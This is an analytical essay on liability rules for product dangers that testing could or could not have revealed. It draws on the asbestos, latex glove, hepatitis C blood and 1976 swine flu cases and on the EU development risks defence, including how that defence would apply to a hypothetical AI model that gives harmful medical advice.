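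Negligence has this advantage only when strict liability would leave too few users to reveal the danger. In the earlier example, two or three of the four uses go ahead under strict liability, and they may be enough. Higher stakes can raise the benefit of learning by more than its cost. If the highest value, the cost of care and the harm all double, a safe technology attracts twice as many users and is worth twice as much to each of them on average. The expected benefit from learning rises from 40,000 to 160,000, while the cost of a trial with 4,000 users rises from 16,000 to 24,000. So if strict liability would stop all use, sufficiently high stakes favour negligence. But if some people would use the technology even under strict liability, higher stakes eventually bring in enough of them to reveal the danger, and strict liability is best.

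The argument also depends on who benefits from the lesson. In the model, early users bear the cost of the trial, and other people receive much of the later benefit. A single company that expected to earn most of that benefit might accept losses in the first period even under strict liability. Where the benefit goes to others, it is another uncaptured benefit, which a subsidy could address. In the example, paying each user 6 under strict liability would attract the same 4,000 people. Victims would also receive full compensation, whereas under negligence they bear an expected 24,000 in harm so that everyone can learn from it.

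Goeschl and Pfrommer assume that courts know how many users it takes to reveal the danger and can change the liability rule once they know the result. They also assume that the harm appears in time. A disease that takes thirty years to develop would not appear during a first period of five years, and people might take the absence of injuries as evidence of safety and expand their use. The trial must also be survivable, because its value comes from the decisions people can still make afterwards.

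## Asbestos and the risks that research would have shown

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once widely used in insulation, causes diseases that develop slowly. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, usually becomes detectable ten to twenty-five years or more after a person first inhales the dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about as long. Insulation workers could therefore feel well for much of their careers. When they sued, the manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger to insulation workers before the 1960s.

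### What doctors knew, and when

Much of the medical history appears in the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeals court's decision on an insulation worker's claim. The main dates are these:

| Year | Who | What they found or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Cooke, in England | Found asbestosis in someone who had woven asbestos textiles for twenty years |
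| 1928–29 | British investigators | Studied the problem among textile factory workers |
| 1934 | Doctors in the United States | Reported cases among insulation workers |
| 1938 | Dreessen and colleagues, US Public Health Service | Documented a significant risk in textile factories and urged precautions |
| 1945 | Fleischer, Drinker and colleagues | Found three cases among insulation workers in Navy shipyards and called the work relatively safe |
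| 1947 | American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists | Recommended a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air (2 million from 1968) |
| 1965 | Selikoff and colleagues | Found signs of asbestosis in almost half of 1,522 insulation workers |

By the mid-1930s, doctors agreed that asbestos dust caused lung disease. It was less clear whether insulation workers breathed enough of it to be in danger. The manufacturers later said that doctors had thought only textile workers were at risk, because the air in the mills was far dustier than in places such as shipyards.

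The 1945 study was a poor test, although its result seemed to support them. Ninety-five percent of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, so few could yet have shown signs of the disease, however many would later develop it. Because the study had a low detection probability, its reassuring result should not have changed anyone's mind by much. Fleischer and Drinker themselves cautioned that men who worked steadily in heavy dust would have had considerably more asbestosis.

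Selikoff's team included men with long careers in its study, and over 90 percent of those with more than forty years' experience had abnormalities. These men had started work by about 1925, so by 1945 they had spent some twenty years in the trade. Surveying long-serving insulators in 1945 would have required a different choice of men but no new science, and it would probably have found a good deal of asbestosis.

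Manufacturers could also have measured the dust where insulators worked and compared it with the 1947 limit. The evidence in Borel's case indicated that none of them did this or ever tested how their products affected the workers who used them. The danger to insulators was therefore discoverable for roughly the cost of a medical survey and some air samples.

### Borel and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1964 a doctor who examined him for an insurance policy told him his lungs looked cloudy on an X-ray and advised him to avoid the dust. Doctors diagnosed asbestosis in 1969 and mesothelioma the next year, and Borel died before the trial. No manufacturer had warned insulation workers of the danger during his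 career.

A jury found six manufacturers liable and put the total damages at $79,436. The manufacturers appealed, arguing that the danger had not been foreseeable until about 1968, though one of their own expert witnesses had testified that it was common knowledge in the 1930s that asbestos dust caused asbestosis. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict. It held that a seller has to warn only of dangers it could reasonably have foreseen, but that courts should judge a manufacturer as an expert. A manufacturer must keep up with the science, test its products and do research in proportion to the danger, and it can't rely on others to point out the danger. The judges reasoned that a worker has a right to decide whether to expose himself to a risk, which he can't do if nobody tells him about it.

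The verdict rested on "strict liability", which is a misleading label here. American courts use it for claims about defective products, but the Fifth Circuit said that when the alleged defect is a missing warning, the standard is essentially the same as in negligence. (The jury had found two of the companies strictly liable for failing to warn but not negligent for the same failure, which the judges called puzzling but let stand.) In economic terms, the court applied a negligence rule based on what the firm should have known. In Shavell's model, that rule leads a firm to run every test worth running.

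Even a well-designed rule has less effect when the harm takes decades to appear. Faure and colleagues, following Shavell, list a long delay among the reasons an injurer may never face a lawsuit. A manager deciding in 1945 whether to pay for a survey could expect most claims to arrive after he had retired. The 1973 decision also came too late to affect Borel's exposure to asbestos, although it gave manufacturers of other products a reason to test them.

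### The plea that nobody could have known

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), workers and bereaved families in six cases asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to stop asbestos manufacturers from arguing that the danger had been unknowable. This argument was the state-of-the-art defence, under which a seller is liable only for dangers that science could have discovered at the time of sale. The court assumed, without deciding, that the manufacturers could not have known of the danger, and still refused the defence.

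The court reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and a product sold without a needed warning was unsafe even if nobody could have known to give one. It thought the people who make, sell and buy a product should bear the cost of the injuries it causes, since manufacturers can insure against the chance that it will prove defective and include the premium in its price. It also doubted that juries could decide what had been knowable. Experts would have to speculate about what scientists could have found in a given year, and then about what they would have found if the industry had spent enough on research in earlier years.

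The manufacturers objected that liability can't prevent harm from a danger nobody could have discovered. The court replied that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry invests in safety research. Making manufacturers pay for hazards they failed to discover would give them a reason to invest more.

The New Jersey Supreme Court drew back two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman had grey teeth because her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic several times between 1960, when she was a baby, and 1963. He said it was Declomycin, one of the tetracyclines. Evidence about these drugs had built up slowly. A 1956 article reported that tetracycline collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice, and a 1959 article reported dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses.

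Feldman's expert thought that the manufacturer, Lederle, should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert answered that only controlled studies could have settled the matter, and that permanent teeth developing in 1959, when Declomycin went on sale, would have taken two and a half years to come through. In November 1962 Lederle proposed to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that all its tetracyclines carry a warning. The FDA at first saw too little evidence to include Declomycin, and Lederle added the warning to that drug only in December 1963, after eight doctors had complained about tooth staining.

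The court held that drug manufacturers must warn of dangers they should have known about from information they could reasonably have obtained. It limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances, saying that "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing". But it made the manufacturer prove that the information had not been available, because the manufacturer is the expert and often does the testing. It also held that a manufacturer may have to warn of a danger it learns about, or should have learned about, after the sale. The court sent the case back for a new trial because Lederle clearly knew of the staining by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning.

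The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) that New Jersey law still denied asbestos manufacturers the defence after the change, and that singling them out was constitutional.

### Latex gloves and the rule today

Most American states now excuse a manufacturer from liability for a dangerous design or a missing warning if the danger was not reasonably foreseeable when it sold the product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts adopted this position in 1998. Under it, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced "foreseeable risks of harm". A manufacturer is still strictly liable for an item that departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, even if the manufacturer took all possible care.

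Under the older test, a product's design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is more favourable to victims of unknown hazards, since consumers can't expect a danger that nobody knows about. Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. The legal scholars Twerski and Henderson call the requirement of a reasonable alternative design the strong majority rule in classic design cases.

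A minority of states have held manufacturers liable even for unknowable dangers. Wisconsin was one of them when its Supreme Court decided *Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc.* (2001). Linda Green, a Milwaukee hospital worker, was putting on up to forty pairs of latex gloves per shift by the late 1980s. In 1989 she developed a rash and then breathing trouble. In 1991 doctors diagnosed an allergy to latex proteins, which had also given her asthma. Hospitals generally didn't know at the time that people could develop this allergy. Her experts later estimated that it affected 5 to 17 percent of American health workers.

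The gloves, made by Smith & Nephew, were high in protein and coated with cornstarch powder that carried the proteins into the air. The company did not dispute that production methods already in use in the 1980s could have yielded powderless gloves with less protein. The trial judge told the jury that the company could be liable even if it could not have known of the risk, and the jury awarded Green $1 million. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that foreseeability was irrelevant to strict product liability. It conceded that this liability might do little to reduce future risks, but thought the company should bear the cost because it had created the risk and profited from it. Two justices dissented, calling the majority's language about foreseeability misleading and too broad.

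The allergy was common enough that even a study of 100 health workers could have included between 5 and 17 cases, at the rates Green's experts described. But someone would have had to suspect the gloves first. The allergy also becomes more likely with repeated exposure, so a study done when Green was using one or two pairs per shift might have found far fewer cases. In the 1980s the danger was probably somewhere between unconceived and discoverable at a cost.

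Wisconsin's legislature changed the rule in 2011. Section 895.047 of the Wisconsin Statutes, *Product liability* (2022), now requires "foreseeable risks of harm" for a claim over a design or a warning, and a federal court held in 2019 that the injured person must prove foreseeability in a design case. Green had good evidence of an alternative design, but she would probably lose such a claim today because the allergy was so little known. The statute also bars most claims over products made at least 15 years before the claim arose, with an exception for diseases that take a long time to appear.

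The Wisconsin Supreme Court first interpreted the statute in *Murphy v. Columbus McKinnon Corporation* (2022), a case about lifting tongs that dropped a utility pole on a worker. It held that the consumer test remains as an additional requirement. An injured person must now show both that the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

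### Does liability for unknowable dangers encourage research?

The asbestos history supports the research argument in *Beshada*, because the danger to insulators was discoverable and no manufacturer had looked for it. But the rule in *Borel* already made manufacturers liable for such dangers. *Beshada* added liability for dangers that research could not have found, and for those that a court might wrongly think undiscoverable.

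Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product has a 0.2 probability of a hidden danger that would do harm of 100. A warning would cost nothing and let users avoid 40 of that harm, and a manufacturer that gave it would owe nothing for the remaining 60. A study costs 4 and has probability *q* of detecting the danger if it exists. The study's value to society is 0.2 × 40 × *q*, or 8*q*, so it is worth running if *q* is above 0.5.

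Under *Beshada*, a manufacturer that finds the danger saves the whole 100, because it can then warn users and avoid liability. The study is therefore worth 20*q* to the manufacturer, which will run it whenever *q* is above 0.2. As in the earlier testing example, a manufacturer judged by what it should have known runs the study only when it is worthwhile, and one that can plead ignorance of any unstudied danger never runs it.

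| *q* | Should the manufacturer run the study? | Does it under *Beshada*? | Does it if courts judge correctly what it should have known? | Does it if courts excuse any unstudied danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No | No |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

When *q* is 0, the research argument fails, and liability can help only by influencing how much of the activity firms do and what general precautions they take. When *q* is 0.3, *Beshada* leads to too much research. *Beshada* improves on the other rules only if courts would otherwise mistake a danger that nobody looked for, such as one with a *q* of 0.6, for one that nobody could have found.

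That mistake is easy to make when the firm on trial controls most of the evidence. *Feldman* addressed it by requiring the manufacturer to prove that the information was unavailable, which is difficult for a firm that never looked. This seems better than *Beshada*'s answer, because it keeps much of the incentive to do research while excusing a firm that can show there was nothing to find. But it still requires the kind of trial that the *Beshada* court wanted to avoid.

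Calabresi and Klevorick argued that hindsight liability can also distort how much care firms take. Suppose a product has the same 0.2 probability of doing harm of 100, no test exists, and special care costing 18 would reduce the harm to 20. The expected total of harm and the cost of care is 20 without special care and 22 with it, so the firm should not take it. But if the danger proves real, a court using hindsight will find that spending 18 to prevent harm of 80 was worthwhile. The firm can avoid expected damages of 20 by spending 18, so it takes too much care. Faure and colleagues also report John Calfee and Richard Craswell's argument that a firm may instead take too little care, because later information might show that its conduct was less risky than it had seemed.

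Judging firms by the state of the art does not solve the problem. Ben-Shahar compared the two standards in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998), using a model where a manufacturer can run more tests before marketing a new product or add safety measures before or after marketing it. According to Goeschl and Pfrommer's summary, each standard leads to either too much or too little care, except that negligence judged by the state of the art gives the right incentive to invest in safety devices before marketing. This exception does not cover safety measures added after marketing, which are often the only ones available against a danger discovered in use.

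## Hepatitis C in donated blood and the European defence for undiscoverable defects

Most European countries, like most American states, excuse a producer from liability for a danger that the state of the art could not have revealed. The European rule is called the *development risks defence*, and the leading English decision on it concerns blood transfusions. Blood services knew that some donated blood carried a form of hepatitis, but for a time nobody could tell which donations were infected.

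### A known hazard without a test

Hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, can spread through transfusions. British blood services began screening all donations for the hepatitis B virus in December 1972, but some patients still fell ill. By 1975 researchers had realised that neither hepatitis A nor B was causing these cases, and they called the illness non-A, non-B hepatitis. Scientists at Chiron, an American company, identified the virus in the spring of 1988, and it became known as hepatitis C. Many infected people have few symptoms, but about a fifth of those with a lasting infection develop cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, within twenty years.

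In *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), the High Court of Justice heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood they received from March 1988 onwards. They relied on a 1985 European directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective products, and did not accuse the blood service of negligence. The United Kingdom had put the directive into force on 1 March 1988, when nobody had yet announced the discovery of the virus and no test could detect it directly.

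Two indirect tests were available. One measured a liver enzyme whose level rises with hepatitis, but also with heavy drinking or excess weight. The other checked for traces of a past hepatitis B infection, on the theory that donors who had caught hepatitis B were more likely to have caught hepatitis C. American blood banks introduced both tests from September 1986, but British ones never did. According to evidence at the trial, the two tests together would have caught about 40 percent of infected donations.

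Ortho, another American company, released details of a direct test in April 1989. Japan began screening that November, France in March 1990 and the United Kingdom in September 1991. The test's first version detected about 90 percent of infections with one main type of the virus, but only 32 percent of infections with several others.

British experts had reasons for going slowly. In August 1989 two of them estimated that 0.5 to 1 percent of donations would test positive. The service would have to contact and counsel between 12,500 and 25,000 donors before anyone knew what a positive result meant for a healthy person. Government advisers also wanted American approval of the test, a second test to confirm positive results, and later a comparison with a rival product. The judge, Mr Justice Burton, thought none of this justified waiting beyond 1 March 1990, and that the indirect tests should have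 been in use by March 1988. Harold Gunson, the service's former national director, told him that in retrospect they should have acted differently.

### What the producer has to prove

Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the producer was at fault. The European Commission first proposed making producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. In the final text, a producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the date of supply was "not such as to enable the existence of the defect to be discovered".

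Under the United Kingdom's version, the defence depended instead on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because it is easier to show that a reasonable company would have missed a defect than that nobody could have found it. The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) because British courts could still apply the wording as the directive required. But it held that the directive's test is the most advanced knowledge in existence, in any industry, not what the producer knew or what companies in its field usually did. That knowledge must also have been accessible, and the court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means.

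The defence is harder to establish than a plea of reasonable care because the cost of discovery is irrelevant to it. In the earlier testing example, even a perfect test was worth only 10, so a firm that declined to pay 12 for it was not negligent. The firm's development risks defence would still fail, because the knowledge needed to find the danger existed. This is economically desirable, since having to pay for the harm gives the firm a reason to limit the activity. But if no existing method could have found the danger, the firm pays nothing and loses that reason, along with most of its reason to take general precautions.

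### The hazard and the individual bag

The blood service admitted that it had known of the hazard in general, but argued that the defence concerned the particular bag of blood, and that no accessible knowledge would have enabled it to find the virus in that bag. The claimants replied that once a producer knows a defect can occur, he supplies the product at his own risk.

Burton agreed with the claimants. He thought the defence exists to keep fear of unknown dangers from discouraging innovation, and that the service's reading would have extended it to known dangers. He accepted that the defence could cover a fault that affects occasional items, but only until accessible information reveals that the fault occurs. The service also could not say that patients had accepted the risk, because doctors knew about it but rarely told them. Burton held that the public was entitled to expect blood free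 from infection.

His judgment describes how courts elsewhere had disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence when a mineral water bottle exploded because of an undetectable crack, since the danger of reusable bottles was well known. A court in Amsterdam allowed it for HIV-infected blood because the infection was too recent for any practical test to detect. An Australian court excused the seller of oysters that carried hepatitis A, though under a statute that referred more clearly to the particular goods. The European Court of Justice had not addressed the question in 1997.

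Whether a risk was discoverable therefore depends on what someone would have had to discover. Researchers already knew about the hazard in the blood supply, but until 1989 no direct test could find the virus in a given bag. If the service knows only that about one bag in a hundred is infected, the figure Burton used, it can't tell which bag to discard, but it can still warn patients, turn away riskier donors and set money aside for claims. A surgeon can work out from the same figure that a patient who receives five bags from different donors has about a 5 percent chance of infection, and can consider whether the operation needs so much blood.

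The firm in the earlier example was in the same position when it knew that its activity had a 0.2 probability of being dangerous but had no way to test whether it was. Strict liability can influence such a firm, which is a good economic reason for Burton's reading.

The reason is weaker for blood itself. The service was obliged to supply hospitals, and a patient who would otherwise bleed to death gains far more from a transfusion than any producer could charge for it. *Innovators in the Crossfire* notes that an Illinois court imposed strict liability for undetectable hepatitis in blood in 1970 and that the state's legislature later overruled the decision. The prospect of liability might have brought the direct test into use sooner, but Burton's judgment came almost ten years after screening began. Its main practical effect was compensation, which Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* estimates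 at more than £6 million.

Burton also worked out what would have followed if the service had been right about the law. Between March 1988 and March 1990, the best available precaution was the pair of indirect tests. They would have missed 60 percent of infected donations, so any particular infection would probably have gone undetected. The service would therefore have had a complete defence for those two years, even though it had run neither test. The tests would have stopped 400 of every 1,000 infected bags, and the service would have owed nothing for any of them. On that reading, a test affects liability only if its detection probability *q* is above 0.5, however cheap it is and however much harm it would prevent. After March 1990, the direct and indirect tests together would have caught at least 70 percent of infections with each main type of the virus, so the defence would have failed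 even on the service's reading.

### Opt-outs and the case for keeping the defence

The 1985 directive allowed each country to remove the defence. According to BusinessEurope (2004), an industry association, Finland and Luxembourg had removed it completely, and France, Germany and Spain had removed it for particular sectors. Ann also mentions separate German statutes, including ones on medicines and genetic engineering, that cover some dangers beyond the state of the art.

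The European Commission asked the Fondazione Rosselli, a research institute in Turin, to study the defence's economic effects. In *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* (2004), Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues concluded that the defence is important for balancing innovation against consumer protection. They predicted that without it firms would make more small improvements and refine their production methods, but would do less basic research, offer less variety and attempt fewer radically new products. They also expected insurance to cost more in some industries and to be unavailable where unknown risks matter most. Faure and colleagues also note that insurers usually need some knowledge of a risk before they will cover it.

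Alaimo and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these predictions is thin. Few court cases had been decided on the defence, and parties kept their settlements confidential. Finland and Luxembourg made up too little of the European market for a statistical comparison. A company's liability also depends on where it sells a product, and most leading companies sold in countries with and without the defence. The team therefore relied on economic theory, a survey, interviews and case studies. It found no difference in insurance rates between countries that had applied the directive differently, which does not support the prediction about insurance costs.

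Two of the study's leaders, Calderini and Cantamessa, observed at a workshop on it that courts seemed to read the defence so narrowly that it had little practical value to producers (*The Economic Impact of Development Risk Clause*, 2003). That is hard to reconcile with the defence having a large effect on innovation, unless firms overestimate their protection or use the defence to bargain for cheaper settlements.

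Even good evidence of a fall in radical innovation would not show whether the lost products would have done more good than harm. Alaimo and colleagues also criticised the defence for sometimes giving an industry too little reason to advance the state of the art in safety. They suggested funds to compensate victims, or a narrower defence that a producer would lose if it had been negligent in assessing unknown risks. The narrower defence would bring the law closer to a negligence standard based on what a firm should have known.

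### The new directive and control after release

The European Union kept the defence when it replaced the 1985 directive, but changed the time at which knowledge counts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that first go on the European market on or after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier ones. (The original text covered products supplied "after 9 December 2026", the wording that also appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). That would have left products released on 9 December itself under neither directive, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

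The new directive treats software, whose status was unclear under the old rules, as a product. This includes AI systems used through the cloud, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss of non-professional data. Companies can't claim for their own losses, so a business would need another legal basis to sue over an AI agent that disrupted its network. A person who has lost only money would also need one. An injured person with a plausible claim can demand relevant evidence from the manufacturer, possibly including its test records.

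The defence now refers to knowledge when the product went on the market or "during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply software updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it throughout. A manufacturer might argue from the word "or" that ignorance at release is enough for the defence, but that reading would make the reference to later control almost pointless, and courts have tended to read the old defence narrowly.

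The European Union adds in the directive's preamble that manufacturers should remain liable for harmful behaviour they did not expect if they designed the product so that such behaviour could develop. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't cancel an article, so AI developers can still plead the defence.

Countries can again depart from the defence. A country that already holds producers liable for undiscoverable defects may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026, so Finland and Luxembourg can continue without the defence. A country may also remove the defence for a specific category of products, but it must justify this on public interest grounds, go no further than necessary and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try this second option to make frontier AI developers liable for undiscoverable defects.

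### A failure described a month after release

Suppose a developer releases a model to paying customers on 1 March 2027 and runs it on its own servers. On 1 April outside researchers publish their finding that the model recommends dangerous doses of common medicines when users describe their symptoms in a certain way. One user follows such advice and falls ill on 15 March, and another does so on 15 April. Assume that a court finds the model defective.

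The date of publication does not prove that the failure was undiscoverable on 1 March. The researchers may have taken a method published years earlier and tried it on a new model. In that case existing knowledge was enough to find the failure, and the defence fails for both injuries, even if the search would have taken the developer many thousands of trials. The developer, which bears the burden of proof, has a better argument if the researchers needed a technique invented in late March, or if the failure only became visible in the records of millions of conversations.

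If European courts follow Burton's reading, the developer faces another difficulty, because researchers may already have known that models sometimes give dangerous medical advice, even though nobody had found this way of triggering it. Whether the hazard counts as known then depends on how broadly the court describes it. The defence would never succeed if the court described the hazard as AI models doing unexpected things, which people have long known they can do, and it would nearly always succeed if the court described it as the exact wording that produces a particular dose, which nobody knows in advance. In the blood case, it was enough that doctors knew some transfusions caused a liver disease, before anyone had identified the virus. By analogy, it would probably be enough that a known kind of use was known to cause this kind of harm, even if nobody understood why.

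Suppose, though, that the failure really was unknown and undiscoverable until 1 April. The likely results are these:

| | Illness on 15 March | Illness on 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive, if it covers the model | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |
| 2024 directive, developer can update the model | Defence probably succeeds | Defence fails |
| 2024 directive, developer gave up control at release | Defence succeeds | Defence succeeds |
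| 2024 directive, country has removed the defence for such models | No defence | No defence |

The "probably" is there because the first user could argue that any discovery during the period of control defeats the defence, even one made after the injury. The directive does not clearly rule out this form of hindsight liability. The developer may also have very little time to react. Burton thought knowledge counts as soon as it is accessible, with no allowance for the time it takes to spread. On that view, the developer would be liable for an illness on 2 April even if no engineer could have corrected the model by then.

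The new rule gives developers a reason to take some general precautions but not others. Suppose the failure does harm of 10 a day, nobody can discover it for the first 30 days, and the developer then takes 20 days to withdraw the faulty version. The total harm is 500, and the developer pays for the last 200. Cutting the withdrawal time from 20 days to 2 would prevent harm of 180 and save the developer the same amount. A staged release that halved the number of users in the first 30 days would prevent harm of 150 but save the developer nothing. Without the defence, the developer would have a reason to take both precautions.

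The rule also gives developers a reason to give up control of their models. If a developer sells copies of a model that it can't update, a court will judge it only by what was discoverable at release. But giving up control removes one of the best precautions against a danger that nobody foresaw, which is the ability to correct the model later. The incentive may be weak in practice, because customers would probably object to a model that nobody could correct, and a court might find it defective for that reason.

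Suppose a rival laboratory had found the same failure in its own model in February and kept quiet. Burton suggested that unpublished research held inside one company's laboratory might not count as accessible. If so, the rival's discovery would not defeat this developer's defence, and the developer's customers would get no compensation under the directive for harm they suffered before 1 April. The rival could hardly claim that the defect in its own model was undiscoverable.

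## The 1976 swine flu vaccine and a risk that only mass use revealed

Blood services knew which disease their product could carry, but in 1976 the makers of an American swine flu vaccine and their insurers refused to go ahead because they feared injuries that nobody had yet seen.

In February 1976 a soldier died during an influenza outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratory tests found a swine virus at the base that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, recall that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits and that people under 50 had no antibodies to it. The two men ran the vaccination programme at the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate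 every American, and Congress soon voted $135 million for it.

### A vaccine that nobody would insure

Four companies were to make the vaccine, and their insurers began to pull out before the trials started. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, date the first notice to 8 April, when an insurer told Merck that from July it would not cover swine flu claims or the cost of defending them. The other three companies received similar notices in May. Later that month one of them, Merrell, refused to continue unless the government covered all liability except for Merrell's own negligence. On 25 June the insurers' trade association said none of the four would find cover anywhere. The companies then put off bottling the vaccine.

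The insurers were worried about the courts, not about any unusual danger in the vaccine. In *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to an infant who caught polio after a vaccination, because the maker had not given an adequate warning. Experts had testified that the vaccine did not cause the illness. *Vaccines and Product Liability*, in the AEI Journal on Government and Society, explains that the decision made manufacturers fear having to pay for any condition a jury blamed on a vaccine, even one that medical science had not linked to it. With 200 million doses planned, even groundless claims would be expensive to handle. In July the association told the government that the legal climate was too unsettled for insurers to calculate a premium. It added that the industry had lost more than $7 billion on product liability in two years, and that the government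 ought to defend the claims itself.

Faure and colleagues describe an alternative for risks that insurers can't price, in which firms agree in advance to share whatever losses occur, without anyone having to estimate a probability. But this would have protected four companies making much the same vaccine very little, because a side effect would probably have hit all of them at once.

Congress ended the deadlock in August, after an unexplained outbreak in Philadelphia (now known as Legionnaires' disease) had briefly looked like swine flu. *Public Law 94-380* (1976) made the federal government the only defendant in claims over injuries from the vaccine. Injured people could use any theory of liability that state law allowed against the maker, including strict liability. The government could then recover its costs from a maker that had been negligent or had broken its contract. The law also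 barred the makers from profiting from the vaccine.

### Forty-five million vaccinations

Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu shot. The syndrome causes the immune system to attack the nerves, leading to weakness and sometimes paralysis. About 4 percent of patients die within a year and 10 to 20 percent are permanently disabled, according to *Simulation Study of the Effect of Influenza and Influenza Vaccination*. A state official called the CDC, which showed little interest in a single case. Within days, Minnesota and Alabama had reported six more. By 14 December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of those patients had received the vaccine in the month before they fell ill.

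The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Swine flu had not spread anywhere, and almost all of the few people who had caught it since Fort Dix had been in contact with pigs. In January the government's advisers estimated that the vaccine caused one case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations. A recent review, *Triggers of Guillain–Barré Syndrome*, puts the figure at roughly one in 100,000, which would mean about 450 extra cases.

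Compensation came slowly. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, reported that the government had paid 11 claims by December 1978, for a total of about $36,600 (GAO 1979). People had filed another 3,329 claims for $3.16 billion, and most were still pending, so the early payments were a poor guide to the final cost. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) counted almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits. The Department of Justice took an average of 403 days to recommend how to handle a claim. In lawsuits over Guillain-Barré, the government agreed that people who had developed it after vaccination needed to prove only that the vaccine had caused it. Proving this could still be difficult, as it was for a man who fell ill sixteen weeks after his shot.

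### Why a trial would have missed it

The first trials, in April, were to include 3,000 volunteers. Sencer and Millar call the trials of this vaccine the largest ever held for influenza. If a vaccine causes one case per 100,000 people, the probability that a group of *n* vaccinated people includes no such case is (1 − 0.00001)*ⁿ*. For a 95 percent chance of at least one case, *n* has to be about 300,000. A trial that vaccinated 3,000 people would have had a 3 percent chance of including one.

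Even then, a single case would not show that the vaccine was responsible. Guillain-Barré affects about two people in 100,000 every year, as *Is an Increased Risk of Developing Guillain–Barré Syndrome Associated with Seasonal Influenza* reports, so some vaccinated people would develop it anyway. Assume that the vaccine's effect appears within six weeks:

| People vaccinated | Chance of at least one case caused by the vaccine | Expected cases caused by the vaccine | Expected cases that would have happened anyway |
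|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1 million | Almost 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 45 million | Almost 100% | 450 | 100 |

If researchers vaccinated 300,000 people and gave another 300,000 a dummy injection, they might see four cases in the first group and one in the second. But even if the vaccine were harmless, five cases would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically convincing result, the researchers would need more than a million people in each group. That is roughly 700 times as many as the April trials were to include, and enough to make the trial itself a mass vaccination.

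The possibility of this danger was known in advance, but only use of the vaccine could reveal how often it happened. The doctor who ran the CDC's surveillance centre expected some nerve complications and considered Guillain-Barré one of three likely ones, but he had no idea how common it would be. The medical literature gave him little help. Sencer and Millar note that doctors had by then linked the syndrome to more than 50 kinds of preceding event, including being struck by lightning.

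The surveillance centre was a general precaution, and a staged release would have made it more effective. More than a million people received the vaccine in the first ten days. If the programme had then paused for six weeks, the CDC could have expected about twelve cases among them, when two would be normal. That would probably have been enough to alert it, provided that doctors reported the cases, and the pause could have spared most of the other 440 people. But a six-week pause at the start of the flu season would have done great harm if an epidemic had been coming.

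Researchers still measure this side effect mainly after a vaccine is in mass use. *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* used English health records to study a vaccine against RSV, a common respiratory virus. It estimated about 23 extra cases per million doses, more than twice the 1976 rate.

### Caution or the loss of a useful product?

The firm in the earlier example only cut back under strict liability, but the vaccine's suppliers were ready to stop altogether. If Congress had let them stop, about 450 people would have avoided a serious illness, and nobody would have been harmed by going without the vaccine, because the epidemic never came.

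But in the spring of 1976 nobody knew that the pandemic would not come. If a pandemic had killed half a million of the roughly 210 million Americans, as many as in 1918, about 107,000 of the deaths would have been among the 45 million people who were later vaccinated. A vaccine that protected 60 percent of them would have saved about 64,000 lives. Even if a case of Guillain-Barré were as bad as a death, vaccinating these people was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.7 percent. For a pandemic a tenth as deadly, the chance would have to be above 7 percent.

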